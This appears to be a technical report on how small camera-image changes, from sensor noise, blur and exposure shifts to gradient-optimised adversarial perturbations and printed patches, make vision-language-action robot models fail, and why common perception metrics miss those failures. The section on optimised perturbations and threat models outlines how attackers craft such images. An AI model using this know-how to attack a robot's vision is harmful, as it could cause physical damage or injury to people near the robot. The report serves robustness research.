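# Small image perturbations and action failures in vision-language-action models

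## How does a vision-language-action model turn a camera image into robot motion?

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot or a vehicle. Older robots used separate programs for seeing, planning and motor control. A VLA model does all three in one network. Developers train it mostly by imitation, using recordings of people steering robots by remote control. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes this single-network design as increasingly dominant for general-purpose robots.

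Slight changes to the camera image can make these models send the robot arm to the wrong place, even when every object in the scene is still easy to recognise. Such changes include noise, haze, a shift in exposure and patterns that an attacker has computed. Object-recognition scores can miss the problem because they don't measure where the arm goes. Following one camera frame through a model shows where such a change enters and what it can alter.

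### From pixels to seven numbers

OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model with public weights and code, is a convenient example. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a pipeline that starts with an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into numerical features, divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid of tiles and computes a list of numbers for each. Papers usually call these tiles patches, a word that also refers to a kind of attack. OpenVLA runs two encoders side by side and joins their outputs. SigLIP was trained on images paired with text, so its features track what things are. DINOv2 was trained on images alone, and *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits encoders of this type with capturing the fine geometry needed for precise handling.

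A small network called the projector then converts the tile features into the format that a language model uses for words. The language backbone, in this case Llama 2, takes in the converted features and the instruction and outputs an action.

Developers disagree about how much to change the encoder during robot training. Li and colleagues write that it is typically frozen or adjusted lightly, to preserve what it learned from web images. OpenVLA's developers got better results by retraining it. On a set of real-robot tasks with two trial models, the success rate was 80.0 percent with retrained encoders and 46.7 percent with frozen ones. OpenVLA's developers suspect that an encoder that hasn't been retrained misses spatial detail needed for precise control. If so, the encoder in a working VLA model may differ quite a bit from the version whose recognition scores were published.

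The action for a single arm is usually seven numbers. Three give the gripper's movement along the x, y and z axes, three give its rotation, and the last opens or closes it. A robot with two arms, a wheeled base and a moving torso takes about 18 numbers, and a driving model outputs points along a path.

### Tokens, regression and flow matching

OpenVLA outputs its seven numbers as a sequence of discrete tokens, one per number, the same way a chatbot produces words. The usual range of each number in the training data is divided into 256 equal bins, and each bin replaces a rarely used token in the language model's vocabulary. On a range scaled from −1 to 1, each bin is about 0.008 wide. The training loss depends only on the probability of the correct bin, so a neighbouring bin and one at the far end of the range count as equally wrong. An image change that alters which bin ranks highest could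 therefore shift the output by one bin or by a hundred.

Direct regression computes the numbers in an action without using the vocabulary. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) fitted OpenVLA with a small output network that does this, and trained it to minimise the average absolute difference from the demonstrator's action. They called the result OpenVLA-OFT.

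Flow matching starts from random numbers and turns them into an action step by step. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, trained their model by mixing demonstrated actions A with random noise ε:

A(τ) = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1

The network v learns the direction that leads from the noise back to the demonstration. To act, the model begins with pure noise at τ = 0 and takes ten steps:

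A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v(A(τ), o)

The letter o stands for everything the model has observed: the images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles. The camera image therefore influences all ten steps. A smaller network, called the action expert, computes these steps from the backbone's internal features. Diffusion, a closely related method, also removes noise in stages.

Because the starting noise is random, the same image can yield a slightly different action each time. Action deviation is the distance between the action predicted from the clean image and the one predicted from the perturbed image. Unless both runs use the same random numbers, ordinary variation would be mistaken for an effect of the perturbation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) reset the random seed before each run for this reason in *Lost in Fog*, a study of a driving model.

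### Motor commands, action chunks and the closed loop

The robot still has to convert the model's actions into motor commands. In *π0.5* (2025), the robot's arms receive target positions 50 times a second, and simple controllers pull each joint towards its target, with a force that grows with the distance and some damping. There is no path planning or collision detection in between, so a wrong target from the network goes straight to the controllers.

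Most recent models also predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, from each observation. The robot executes some or all of the chunk before the model receives the next observation. π0 predicts 50 actions at a time. Its fastest robots execute 25 of them in half a second before the model receives a new image, and the slower arms execute 16 in 0.8 seconds. Kim and colleagues had OpenVLA-OFT execute its chunks in full, so their two-armed robot carried out 25 actions over one second from a single set of images.

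Predicting actions in chunks makes robots faster and usually more successful. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, chunks combined with faster decoding raised the average success rate by 14 percentage points. Chunks can both help and hurt robustness, though. The model uses fewer images, so it has fewer chances to receive a bad one, but when it does, the robot cannot correct course until the chunk ends.

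Between chunks, the robot works in closed loop, meaning that each action changes the scene that the next image shows. This gives the robot a chance to recover from mistakes, but the models that Kim and colleagues tested differed widely in how well they did so. π0 missed a green pepper and tried the grasp again, while RDT-1B, another VLA model, missed a bowl and went on pouring ingredients into empty space. They suspect that RDT-1B relied too much on joint readings and too little on the cameras. An early error can also affect later images. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task in closed loop, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that complete the task.

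### How small is a small change?

A perturbation is any change to the input image that leaves the task and its correct action unchanged. Looking at a single pixel makes it easier to compare the sizes of perturbations. A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. A mid-grey pixel has the value 128 in all three.

Researchers often limit a perturbation with an L-infinity bound, which caps how much any single value in the image may change. Under a bound of 4/255, a grey pixel with value 128 can end up anywhere from 124 to 132. That is a change of at most 1.6 percent of the full scale, which a viewer would struggle to see. The cap applies to each value separately, so all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image can change at once.

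The table compares this with some other changes. The noise and brightness settings come from Priyadershi and Frtunikj, and the pixel values are calculated from those settings.

| Change to the image | What a mid-grey value of 128 becomes |
|---|---|
| L-infinity bound of 4/255 | 124 to 132 |
| L-infinity bound of 8/255 | 120 to 136 |
| Random noise, standard deviation 10 | 118 to 138 in about two cases out of three |
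| Random noise, standard deviation 70 | 58 to 198 in about two cases out of three |
| Brightness × 0.4 (tunnel, dusk) | 51 |
| Brightness × 1.6 (sun glare) | 205 |
| Patch | anything from 0 to 255 inside the patch, still 128 outside it |

Noise, blur, fog and wrong exposure are corruptions, the kind of perturbation that sensors and weather produce. The pixel changes they cause are often much larger than 4/255. Even noise with a standard deviation of 10, which Priyadershi and Frtunikj compare to that of a typical camera sensor, moves nearly 70 percent of values by more than 4 steps. Corruptions are not aimed at the model behind the camera. Fog only partly fits the definition, because a sensible driver slows down in it, which changes the correct action. Priyadershi and Frtunikj accept that moderate increases in error could partly reflect such caution.

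An optimised perturbation, also called adversarial, does have aim. The attacker looks for the change δ that does the most harm within the limit:

maximise L(f(x + δ), a), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 4/255 for every pixel value i

Here x is the clean image with its values rescaled from 0 to 1, f is the model, a is the correct action, and L measures how far the model's output is from a. The attacker usually computes the gradient, which measures how L changes with a tiny change in each pixel value. The attacker then shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises L, moves any value that has passed the limit back to it, and repeats.

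A patch is a small visible pattern that can have any content within a limited area. A square 22 pixels wide covers about one percent of a 224-by-224 image. An attacker can print a patch and leave it on the table, whereas making a faint change across the whole frame generally requires access to the image data between the camera and the model.

The threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker knows and can change, matters as much as the size of the perturbation. Computing an exact gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access, which anyone can get for OpenVLA and π0 because their weights are public. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, or prepare the perturbation on a different model and hope it also works on the target. White-box tests are useful for finding out how badly a model can fail, but they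 are a poor guide to how often a robot in a home will encounter such an image.

### LIBERO

Most of the evidence on robot arms comes from a simulator. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built a benchmark of 130 household-style tasks to study how robots learn one task after another. Robustness was not its purpose. VLA researchers have since adopted four suites of ten tasks from it, with 50 human demonstrations per task:

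- LIBERO-Spatial always asks for a bowl on a plate, but the scene holds two identical bowls that differ only in where they stand.
- LIBERO-Object changes the object that the arm must pick up and place.
- LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and the layout fixed and changes the goal.
- LIBERO-Long has longer tasks with mixed objects and layouts.

Each task has a goal made of simple statements, such as On(A, B) or Open(X), and the simulator ends the rollout as a success once all of them are true. There is no partial credit, so a rollout that leaves the bowl a centimetre off the plate scores the same as one in which the arm never moves. A rollout in which the arm bumps into things can still count as a success.

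Success rates on unperturbed images vary a lot. The original OpenVLA completes 76.5 percent of rollouts on average but only 53.7 percent on LIBERO-Long, so nearly half of its long-task rollouts fail without any perturbation. OpenVLA-OFT reaches 97.1 percent when it also receives a wrist-camera view and the robot's joint state. With a single camera, it scores 95.3 percent using regression and 95.4 percent using diffusion, so the choice between the two hardly matters on clean images. All these figures measure closed-loop action on clean images and include no perception metric.

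Researchers typically run 500 rollouts per suite, 50 for each task. At a success rate near 97 percent, the standard error for a whole suite is under one percentage point. For a single task with a 90 percent success rate, it is about four points, so a small drop on one task may be due to chance.

### The models that recur

OpenVLA dates from June 2024 and OpenVLA-OFT from February 2025. Physical Intelligence presented π0 in October 2024, π0.5 in April 2025, π*0.6 in November 2025 and π0.7 in April 2026. Since October 2026 it has offered its latest models through a cloud service in beta. π0.7 still pairs a language backbone of four billion parameters with an action expert of 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

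The first model in NVIDIA's GR00T series for humanoid robots, GR00T N1, appeared in March 2025. In April 2026, NVIDIA (2026) released N1.7, an open VLA model that produces action chunks by flow matching. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) announced GR00T 2 on 9 November 2026. GR00T 2 is a world-action model, a robot policy that also predicts how the scene will look after it acts. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, reports that a single diffusion network generates the future frames and the actions together, and that NVIDIA planned to release the weights in December. Findings about OpenVLA or π0 may not carry over to this kind of design.

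The recurring driving model is NVIDIA's Alpamayo R1, a ten-billion-parameter model from 2025. It combines the views of several cameras with the car's recent motion and outputs 64 waypoints, one for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. It also writes a short explanation, for instance that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested it on recorded scenes rather than in closed-loop driving. They measured changes in the planned path and also evaluated the explanation, but not object recognition.

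## What do perception metrics measure, and what do they leave out?

A perception metric scores how well a model recognises or describes a scene, or how faithfully one image reproduces another. Each metric leaves out certain errors. A robot arm can fail because of a one-centimetre error, but most of the common metrics don't measure physical distance.

### A box around a mug

An object detector draws a box around each object that it finds and attaches a label and a confidence value. Evaluators compare each box with the true one using intersection over union (IoU):

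IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them

Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't overlap have an IoU of 0. A box usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

Suppose a mug is 8 cm wide, and the detector's box is the right size but 1.5 cm too far to the right. The detector's box and the true box share 6.5 cm of width and together span 9.5 cm. Their heights are equal and cancel out, so the IoU is 6.5/9.5, or about 0.68, and the detection counts as correct. But if a gripper with 1 cm of clearance on each side of the mug is centred on the detector's box, it will be 1.5 cm off, and one finger will come down on the mug instead of beside it.

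A stricter threshold only partly fixes this. A threshold of 0.7 would reject this detection but accept a box shifted by 1.4 cm, and the gripper would still miss. Rejecting every sideways shift of more than 1 cm would take a threshold of about 0.78, but that number holds only for this mug. On an object 30 cm wide, a shift of 1.5 cm still gives an IoU of 0.90. IoU also doesn't distinguish a box that is shifted from one that is too wide, though the difference can determine whether the grasp succeeds. A box centred on the mug but 11.7 cm wide has the same IoU of 0.68, and a gripper aimed at its centre would pick the mug up.

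Average precision, the standard score for detectors, is computed from these right-or-wrong judgments. Lowering the confidence needed to report an object raises recall, the share of real objects found, but usually lowers precision, the share of reported objects that are real. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over object classes. Once a box passes the IoU threshold, any remaining position error doesn't affect the score. Each object also counts equally, so missing the mug the robot has to fetch lowers the score no more than missing one at the back of a shelf.

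### Labels and answers

ImageNet-C is a standard test of how well image classifiers handle corrupted images. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ordinary photographs, each at five strengths. For each kind, evaluators sum the classifier's error rates over the five strengths and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a 2012 classifier. The mean corruption error is the average of these 15 ratios, usually given as a percentage, and lower is better.

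A robot with a foggy camera needs to locate objects, which mean corruption error does not measure. The classifier outputs only one label per photograph, and "mug" is correct wherever the mug stands. Fog could make a model misjudge the mug's position by several centimetres without changing its mean corruption error.

Visual question answering accuracy is the share of questions about images that a model answers correctly. *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with four options, so guessing earns 25 percent, and it counts unreadable answers as wrong. A position error lowers accuracy only if it changes the answer. For example, a mug that is clearly to the left of a plate is still to the left after a shift of 1.5 cm. The benchmark also filters out questions about spatial relations that are hard to judge. This makes the answers unambiguous, but it removes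 the questions whose answers a small position error would be most likely to change.

The benchmark has a separate test in which the model must point at the right object or area. The two tests can rank models differently. Molmo2-4B, a small open vision-language model, answered 53.0 percent of the task-related questions correctly, and the larger Molmo2-8B answered 50.0 percent. In the pointing test, the smaller model hit the target 26.8 percent of the time and the larger one 44.6 percent. The pointing test also allows some tolerance, so a point at the edge of the target can score the same as one at its centre.

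### Three scores for image fidelity

Fidelity scores compare a changed image directly with the original, with no labels or questions. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) comes from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between corresponding pixel values. *Physical Canvas* (2026) gives the formula for values scaled from 0 to 1:

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels, and higher is better. If every pixel value moves up or down by 4 steps out of 255, the PSNR is 36.1 decibels, whether the directions are random or computed by an attacker. Random noise with a standard deviation of 10 gives about 28 decibels, so such an attack gets a better score than ordinary sensor noise. PSNR also doesn't show where in the image the error lies, because the formula averages over the whole frame.

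The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows u and v from the two images:

SSIM(u, v) = (2μᵤμᵥ + C₁)(2σᵤᵥ + C₂) / ((μᵤ² + μᵥ² + C₁)(σᵤ² + σᵥ² + C₂))

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² is its variance, σᵤᵥ is the covariance between the windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the division stable. SSIM then averages the windows' scores, so a window on the mug has no more influence than one on the wall. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) computes SSIM on brightness alone, so a red cup could turn green at equal brightness without lowering the score, even if the instruction is to pick up the red cup.

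Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a recognition network, often AlexNet, and compares their features instead of their pixels. It adds up the weighted squared differences between the features across several layers, so a lower score means the images are more similar. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* notes that LPIPS agrees with human judgements of image quality better than pixel-level scores do. This agreement is a weakness for predicting action failures, because a change that people would barely notice may still alter a robot's action. LPIPS also averages over the image, and its features come from a different network than the robot's vision encoder.

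The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) points out that PSNR and SSIM can score a blurred average higher than a sharp prediction, and it calls action alignment the missing fidelity metric. In a side experiment in *A Real-Sim-Real (RSR) Loop Framework for Generalizable Robotic Policy Transfer* (2025), Xu, Wang and colleagues added an SSIM term to push simulated images closer to real ones. The real robot performed no better, and the adaptation seemed to become less stable. They suspect that SSIM doesn't track the physical quantities that matter for control, but they didn't test this.

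### Scoring a detector by the plan

Self-driving researchers met this problem years earlier. Many self-driving cars have a separate perception module that passes a list of objects to a planner, so engineers can score the list on its own. Under UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, manufacturers should report at least how often the system misses objects and how often it detects ones that aren't there. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) concluded in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that testing perception for safety was still an open problem.

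One proposal was to measure how much a detector's mistakes change the plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural planner on 1.2 million recorded vehicle trajectories. From a map and two seconds of detected objects, it predicts where the car will be over roughly the next four seconds, as probabilities over a grid of 30 cm squares. They run it once with the true objects, which gives a distribution P, and once with the detector's objects, which gives Q. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are:

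KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all squares x. Adding the results for each future moment gives the planning KL-divergence (PKL), which is zero when the detections are perfect.

In a simplified case, a planner chooses between driving on and stopping. Given the true objects, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to driving on and 0.1 to stopping. A ghost car directly ahead swaps these probabilities, and the divergence is 1.76. A ghost car in a nearby car park changes them only to 0.88 and 0.12, and the divergence is 0.002. Either ghost counts as one false positive in average precision.

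Philion and colleagues then asked online workers which of two sets of faulty detections in the same scene was more dangerous. They picked 75 scenes on which PKL disagreed with the nuScenes Detection Score, which is hand-designed and combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading and speed. Workers agreed with PKL in 79 percent of 730 responses. The detection errors were artificial, and some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task. The study also measured opinions about danger and involved no driving.

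Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, objected that PKL measures how much a perception error changes the plan, which is not the same as how much harm it causes. A falsely detected traffic cone may send a car on a long but harmless detour, so PKL would be high. A slightly misplaced cone may shift the car's path only a little, so PKL would be low, even if the shift makes the car hit the real cone.

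Their alternative, TIP, uses the planner's own utilities, the numbers by which it ranks possible actions. For the best action a* and an alternative a, it computes

Δ = [EU(a*) − EU(a)] with the detected objects − [EU(a*) − EU(a)] with the true objects

where EU is expected utility, and it keeps the lowest Δ over all alternatives. Say that hitting a cone has a utility of −10, hard braking has −5, and the cone really stands at the roadside. Driving on then beats braking by 5. If the detector places the cone in the car's path, driving on loses by 5, so Δ is −10 and the car brakes for nothing. If the detector moves the cone from one roadside to the other, Δ is zero.

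TIP can also differ from PKL on which missed object is worst. Li and Yang simulated a car at 14 metres per second that brakes gently and needs about 30 metres to stop. Missing a stationary vehicle 20 metres ahead makes little difference, because the car would hit it anyway. Missing one at 30 metres causes a crash that the car could only just have avoided. The TIP score was worst for the miss at 30 metres, whereas PKL scores were worse for closer misses. Ten human drivers compared 258 pairs of scenarios and agreed with TIP over PKL 61 percent of the time, a much narrower margin than PKL had over the older score.

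Ordinary detection scores can still be useful. Unlike the studies above, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) measured both perception and driving in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They put 16 laser-based detectors into the same simulated car and drove 36 routes with each. The absolute correlation of average precision was 0.81 with the overall driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. For the average displacement of the planned path, a planner-centric measure, the figures were 0.78 and 0.77. They didn't test PKL itself, and all the detectors fed the same planner.

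The result is useful for choosing between detectors, since the offline scores take minutes and the driving tests take three days per model. But the 16 detectors ranged from half-trained to fully trained, and all received clean data. A score can rank different models well without detecting when a small image change makes one of them fail.

### From vision-language scores to robot control

A VLA model doesn't output a list of objects that an engineer could score, so researchers often test the vision-language model it was built from, which answers questions about images. They usually assume that a better vision-language model makes a better robot controller.

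In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (January 2026) compared nine open vision-language models' average scores on vision-language benchmarks with their performance in robot control. They gave each model the same small output network for actions, retrained the whole model on robot data and ran it in three simulators. To keep the comparison fair, they gave every controller one camera image and no joint readings.

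| Simulator | What it measures | Range across the nine models | Correlation with vision-language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvin | Tasks completed out of five in a row | 3.10 to 4.14 | 0.839 |
| SimplerEnv | Success rate, four tasks | 44.8% to 60.4% | −0.358 |
| LIBERO-Long | Success rate, ten tasks | 43.0% to 55.8% | −0.194 |

Vision-language scores predicted control performance well in one simulator but not at all in the other two. Kosmos-2, the smallest model at 1.7 billion parameters, came last on Calvin but first on SimplerEnv, where it beat a 31-billion-parameter model by nearly 16 percentage points.

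These correlations are rough. With nine models, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 in size to be distinguishable from chance, so the two negative values are consistent with no relationship. On LIBERO-Long, seven of the nine models fall within four points of each other, which leaves little difference for any score to predict. SimplerEnv has only 96 trials per model, which gives a standard error of about five points. The vision-language scores are also uneven, because Zhang and colleagues had to estimate those of three models from specialised tests and then lowered the estimates. This affects the strong Calvin result as much as the weak ones.

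Their before-and-after experiments avoid that problem by comparing the same model with and without extra training. They trained Qwen2.5VL-3B, one of the nine, on extra questions about robot scenes before turning it into a controller. One dataset improved the model's score on that dataset's own test by 60 percent, but the model's Calvin result fell from 3.86 to 3.76. Another raised its pointing accuracy by about 20 percent, and its Calvin result fell to 3.78. These drops are small enough to be noise, but control did not improve along with the perception scores.

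Training the vision encoder helped much more, as it had with OpenVLA. When the encoder was frozen during robot training, the same model's SimplerEnv success rate fell from 48 to 24 percent. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3VL-4B to predict robot actions from real photographs, then froze its encoder for robot training. Its success rate was 45.7 percent when the first stage had included training the encoder and 28.0 percent when it had trained only the language part. They conclude that features suited to answering questions lack some of the fine detail that control needs. These success rates were all measured in simulation on unperturbed images.

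In October 2026, Chen and colleagues found a closer link between perception metrics and robot success. Across 14 manipulation tasks, the rank correlation with success was 0.56 to 0.71 for question-answering accuracy and 0.58 to 0.75 for pointing accuracy, depending on the version of the controller. On ten navigation tasks, accuracy on questions about direction had little relation to success.

The two studies are compatible. Zhang and colleagues compared models, while Chen and colleagues compared tasks, and a task whose target is hard to identify is likely to be hard for a robot as well. Chen and colleagues also counted a rollout as a success if the arm was clearly heading for the right object, even if it never finished the task, and this criterion is closer to perception than a completed grasp is.

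When tested on its own, the vision-language part of the released π0.5 model answered 0.9 percent of the spatial questions correctly, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing. This suggests that it had mostly stopped producing readable answers. A model trained to control robots can apparently lose the ability that question-answering benchmarks measure.

Better perception measures may exist. *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance* (2026) scores an encoder by how well its features predict the state of the simulated scene, and finds that higher scores correlate with higher success rates. Such a score can fall when an estimated position drifts, even if the model's label or answer stays the same.

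### Same number of bits, different robot

Image compression is a more direct test because it changes the image but not the task. *Learned Image Compression for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kim, Ha and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that send camera images to a remote computer over a slow connection. The paper's compressor, SPARC, converts an image into a grid of numbers and sends only some of them. A small network chooses which numbers to send, and it is trained to produce correct robot actions rather than faithful pictures.

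A June 2026 experiment compared ways of choosing which numbers to keep from an image compressor's grid, using 24 simulated kitchen tasks controlled by π0.5. Each method kept about two thirds of the grid. With SPARC's selection, images took 0.053 bits per pixel, or roughly 430 bytes for a 256-by-256 image, and the robot succeeded in 57.2 percent of rollouts. With a saliency rule, which keeps the numbers the compressor expects to vary most, images took 0.054 bits per pixel, and the robot succeeded in 10.9 percent of rollouts.

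The robot's results differed greatly between the two images, but the study doesn't show that the images were equally good. They used the same number of bits, which doesn't guarantee equal fidelity, and the appendix gives no PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS for the saliency images. The comparison also favours SPARC, because the decoder, which rebuilds the image, had trained only with SPARC's choices. Choosing numbers at random gave 0.6 percent success even though two thirds of them still arrived, so unfamiliar gaps may have caused the decoder to fail.

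In a more informative comparison in the appendix, Kim, Ha and colleagues measured PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS on 800 sample images from SPARC and from MS-ILLM, the general-purpose compressor that SPARC is based on. At most bitrates, SPARC's images scored worse on all three metrics but gave the robot higher success rates, so choosing a compressor by these scores would have meant picking the worse one for this robot. SPARC's fidelity also stopped improving at around 0.03 to 0.05 bits per pixel, when the robot was already doing well.

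The robot succeeded only about 41 percent of the time with the original, uncompressed images, against 57 percent with SPARC's, even though the originals have perfect fidelity by definition. This is probably partly because SPARC's decoder was trained on π0.5's action errors and learned to produce images that suit that model. But the same compressor also beat MS-ILLM when π0 controlled the robot, so the benefit isn't limited to π0.5.

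Success also depends heavily on which part of the image is damaged. Covering a random 30 percent of the original image lowered success from 41 to about 35 percent. Covering the 30 percent to which SPARC assigned the most bits, typically around the gripper and the target object, lowered it to 2 percent. The second change is hardly a small perturbation, since it can hide the object the robot has to pick up, and a detector would probably miss that object too. Kim, Ha and colleagues measured image fidelity and robot success but not recognition, so their results don't show how well a detector would have done on these images.

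## How much does ordinary image degradation lower task success?

Blur, noise and bad exposure can leave a VLA model's success rate almost unchanged or reduce it nearly to zero. The drop depends on the model and on the type and strength of the corruption, and success on clean images doesn't predict it well. Researchers usually measure the drop by degrading the camera image or altering the scene in LIBERO, then counting how many rollouts still succeed.

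### Seven models under the same corruptions

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven VLA models on the 40 tasks of the four LIBERO suites. It applied 22 perturbations one at a time, each at three strengths, with five rollouts per task and setting. Each model completed 13,200 perturbed rollouts, plus 200 clean ones for comparison. The visual group contains ten perturbations, including blur, noise, compression, lighting changes, splashes on the lens and a shifted camera. The rest alter the instruction, the joint readings, the motor commands or the objects in the scene.

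The table gives success rates in percent and includes four models not yet introduced in this report. UniVLA predicts abstract "latent" actions and decodes them into movements, CogACT generates actions by diffusion, AVA-VLA keeps track of the task's history, and TBD-VLA fills in action tokens block by block.

| Model | Clean | Ten visual perturbations | All 22 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 56.2 | 62.7 |
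| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 60.9 | 59.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.1 | 57.4 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 51.2 | 49.7 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 57.3 | 58.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 31.2 | 39.7 |

π0.5 ranks first on clean images but fourth under the visual perturbations, where TBD-VLA leads. CogACT trails AVA-VLA by one point on clean images and beats it by six under the visual perturbations. Part of the reshuffling arises because the clean scores never separated these models in the first place. With 200 rollouts, the standard error near 95 percent is about 1.5 points, so a spread from 94 to 97 could easily be chance.

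Some differences between models are much larger than the averages show. Motion blur smears each point of the image along a line, and Chen and colleagues used smears of 5, 9 and 15 pixels. Five pixels is about 2 percent of the width of a 224-pixel image. Averaged over the three strengths, TBD-VLA kept 69 percent of its clean-image success rate and UniVLA kept 2 percent. The next table shows five of the models, with very light JPEG compression for comparison.

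| Model | JPEG, quality 90 | Blur, 5 pixels | Blur, 9 pixels | Blur, 15 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 74.5 | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 64.5 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 61.5 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 53.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 70.0 | 56.0 | 26.5 | 2.0 |
| UniVLA | 50.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Simulating an out-of-focus lens with Gaussian blur gave a similar pattern. At the middle strength, a standard deviation of 1.7 pixels, π0.5 completed 27.0 percent of rollouts, UniVLA 2.0 percent, and TBD-VLA 69.5 percent. Pixel noise and lighting changes affected π0.5 far less. Its success rate fell from 74.0 to 70.0 percent as the standard deviation of the noise rose from about 3 to about 13 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. It stayed between 74 and 75 percent when the simulated lights became up to 75 percent brighter or dimmer.

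### An unexplained loss of 20 to 30 points

The JPEG results in the table above look odd because the five models lose 22 to 34 points relative to clean images at quality 90, where most viewers would struggle to tell a compressed photograph from the original. At quality 20, which compresses images much more, GR00T N1.7 and TBD-VLA do no worse than at quality 90, and both complete 65 percent of tasks.

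Other mild settings show the same loss. π0.5 succeeds in 60.5 to 76.0 percent of runs under the weakest version of each of the 22 perturbations, including a reworded instruction, a faint shadow and one extra object on the table. It does better with five extra objects than with one, at 93.0 percent against 75.5. Perturbations this different are unlikely to lower success by nearly the same amount, so something else about the perturbed runs probably lowers it. Chen and colleagues don't explain what.

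The overall perturbed scores of 40 to 63 percent therefore probably overstate the harm. Comparing one perturbation strength with another is safer, because any hidden loss should affect both. With light JPEG compression as the baseline instead of the clean score, 15 pixels of blur still lower π0.5's success rate from about 75 percent to almost zero, and 5 pixels lower UniVLA's from about 50 percent to 4 percent.

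### Exposure, tone and colour depth

A camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture by setting the exposure, balancing the colours and adjusting the contrast. *RawVLA* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied exposure, sensor noise, colour, tone and bit depth separately in simulation, keeping the scene, the task and the robot's state fixed.

Exposure mattered most. The VLA models did well only within a limited range around the default setting, and their success rates collapsed when the image was severely under- or overexposed. In a related experiment, Liu and colleagues changed the simulator's lighting and left the image processor at its default. π0.5 completed 96.8 percent of LIBERO rollouts in normal light, 59.6 percent in low light and 3.6 percent in extremely low light. Its success rate fell to 76.0 percent with too much light and to 21.8 percent with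 extreme overexposure.

This result and the one in *LIBERO-MOR*, where success changed little with brightness, could both hold because the two studies used different lighting ranges. The lowest light in *RawVLA* may remove detail that no model could recover, so a low success rate there gives little evidence about whether a model can perceive a scene correctly and still act wrongly.

Tone bears more directly on the question because changing it can leave much of the detail in place. The tone curve sets how bright shadows, midtones and highlights are relative to one another. A very flat curve makes the picture look washed out, while a steep one pushes shadows towards black and highlights towards white. A viewer would notice either extreme at once, but the objects stay where they were, and their outlines usually remain visible in a washed-out picture. The models' success stayed high near the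 default curve and fell abruptly once the curve became very flat or very steep.

If success drops abruptly, tests with only a few camera settings can miss the problem. A robot can perform well at two neighbouring settings but fail most rollouts at a slightly more extreme one, which a camera might choose automatically when facing a bright window.

Reducing the bit depth, by contrast, clearly lowered the VLA models' performance only at two bits, or four levels per colour. Performance remained stable at three bits, even though having eight levels per colour breaks smooth surfaces into visible bands and can shift pixel values by up to 18 steps out of 255. That shift is more than four times the 4/255 limit common in tests of optimised perturbations, so the largest pixel change alone is a poor guide to how much an image change harms performance.

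World-action models were more sensitive to image degradation than VLA models, even though they predict future frames. They tolerated the narrowest range of exposure, their success rate fell at lower noise levels, and they did better with warm colours than with cool ones on LIBERO.

### Some kinds of noise do more harm than others

*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on LIBERO with six kinds of noise. The paper classes the noise as black-box attacks, but it is random and uses no information about the model. The table gives failure rates in percent.

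| Noise | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 30 | 21.4 | 86.7 | 19.1 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| Salt-and-pepper | 76.2 | 96.7 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 84.9 |
| Speckle | 33.3 | 87.0 | 45.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Uniform | 28.6 | 90.0 | 21.4 | 66.7 | 51.7 |
| Pseudo-random | 23.8 | 97.0 | 23.8 | 70.8 | 53.8 |
| Differential-privacy style | 14.3 | 66.7 | 85.7 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

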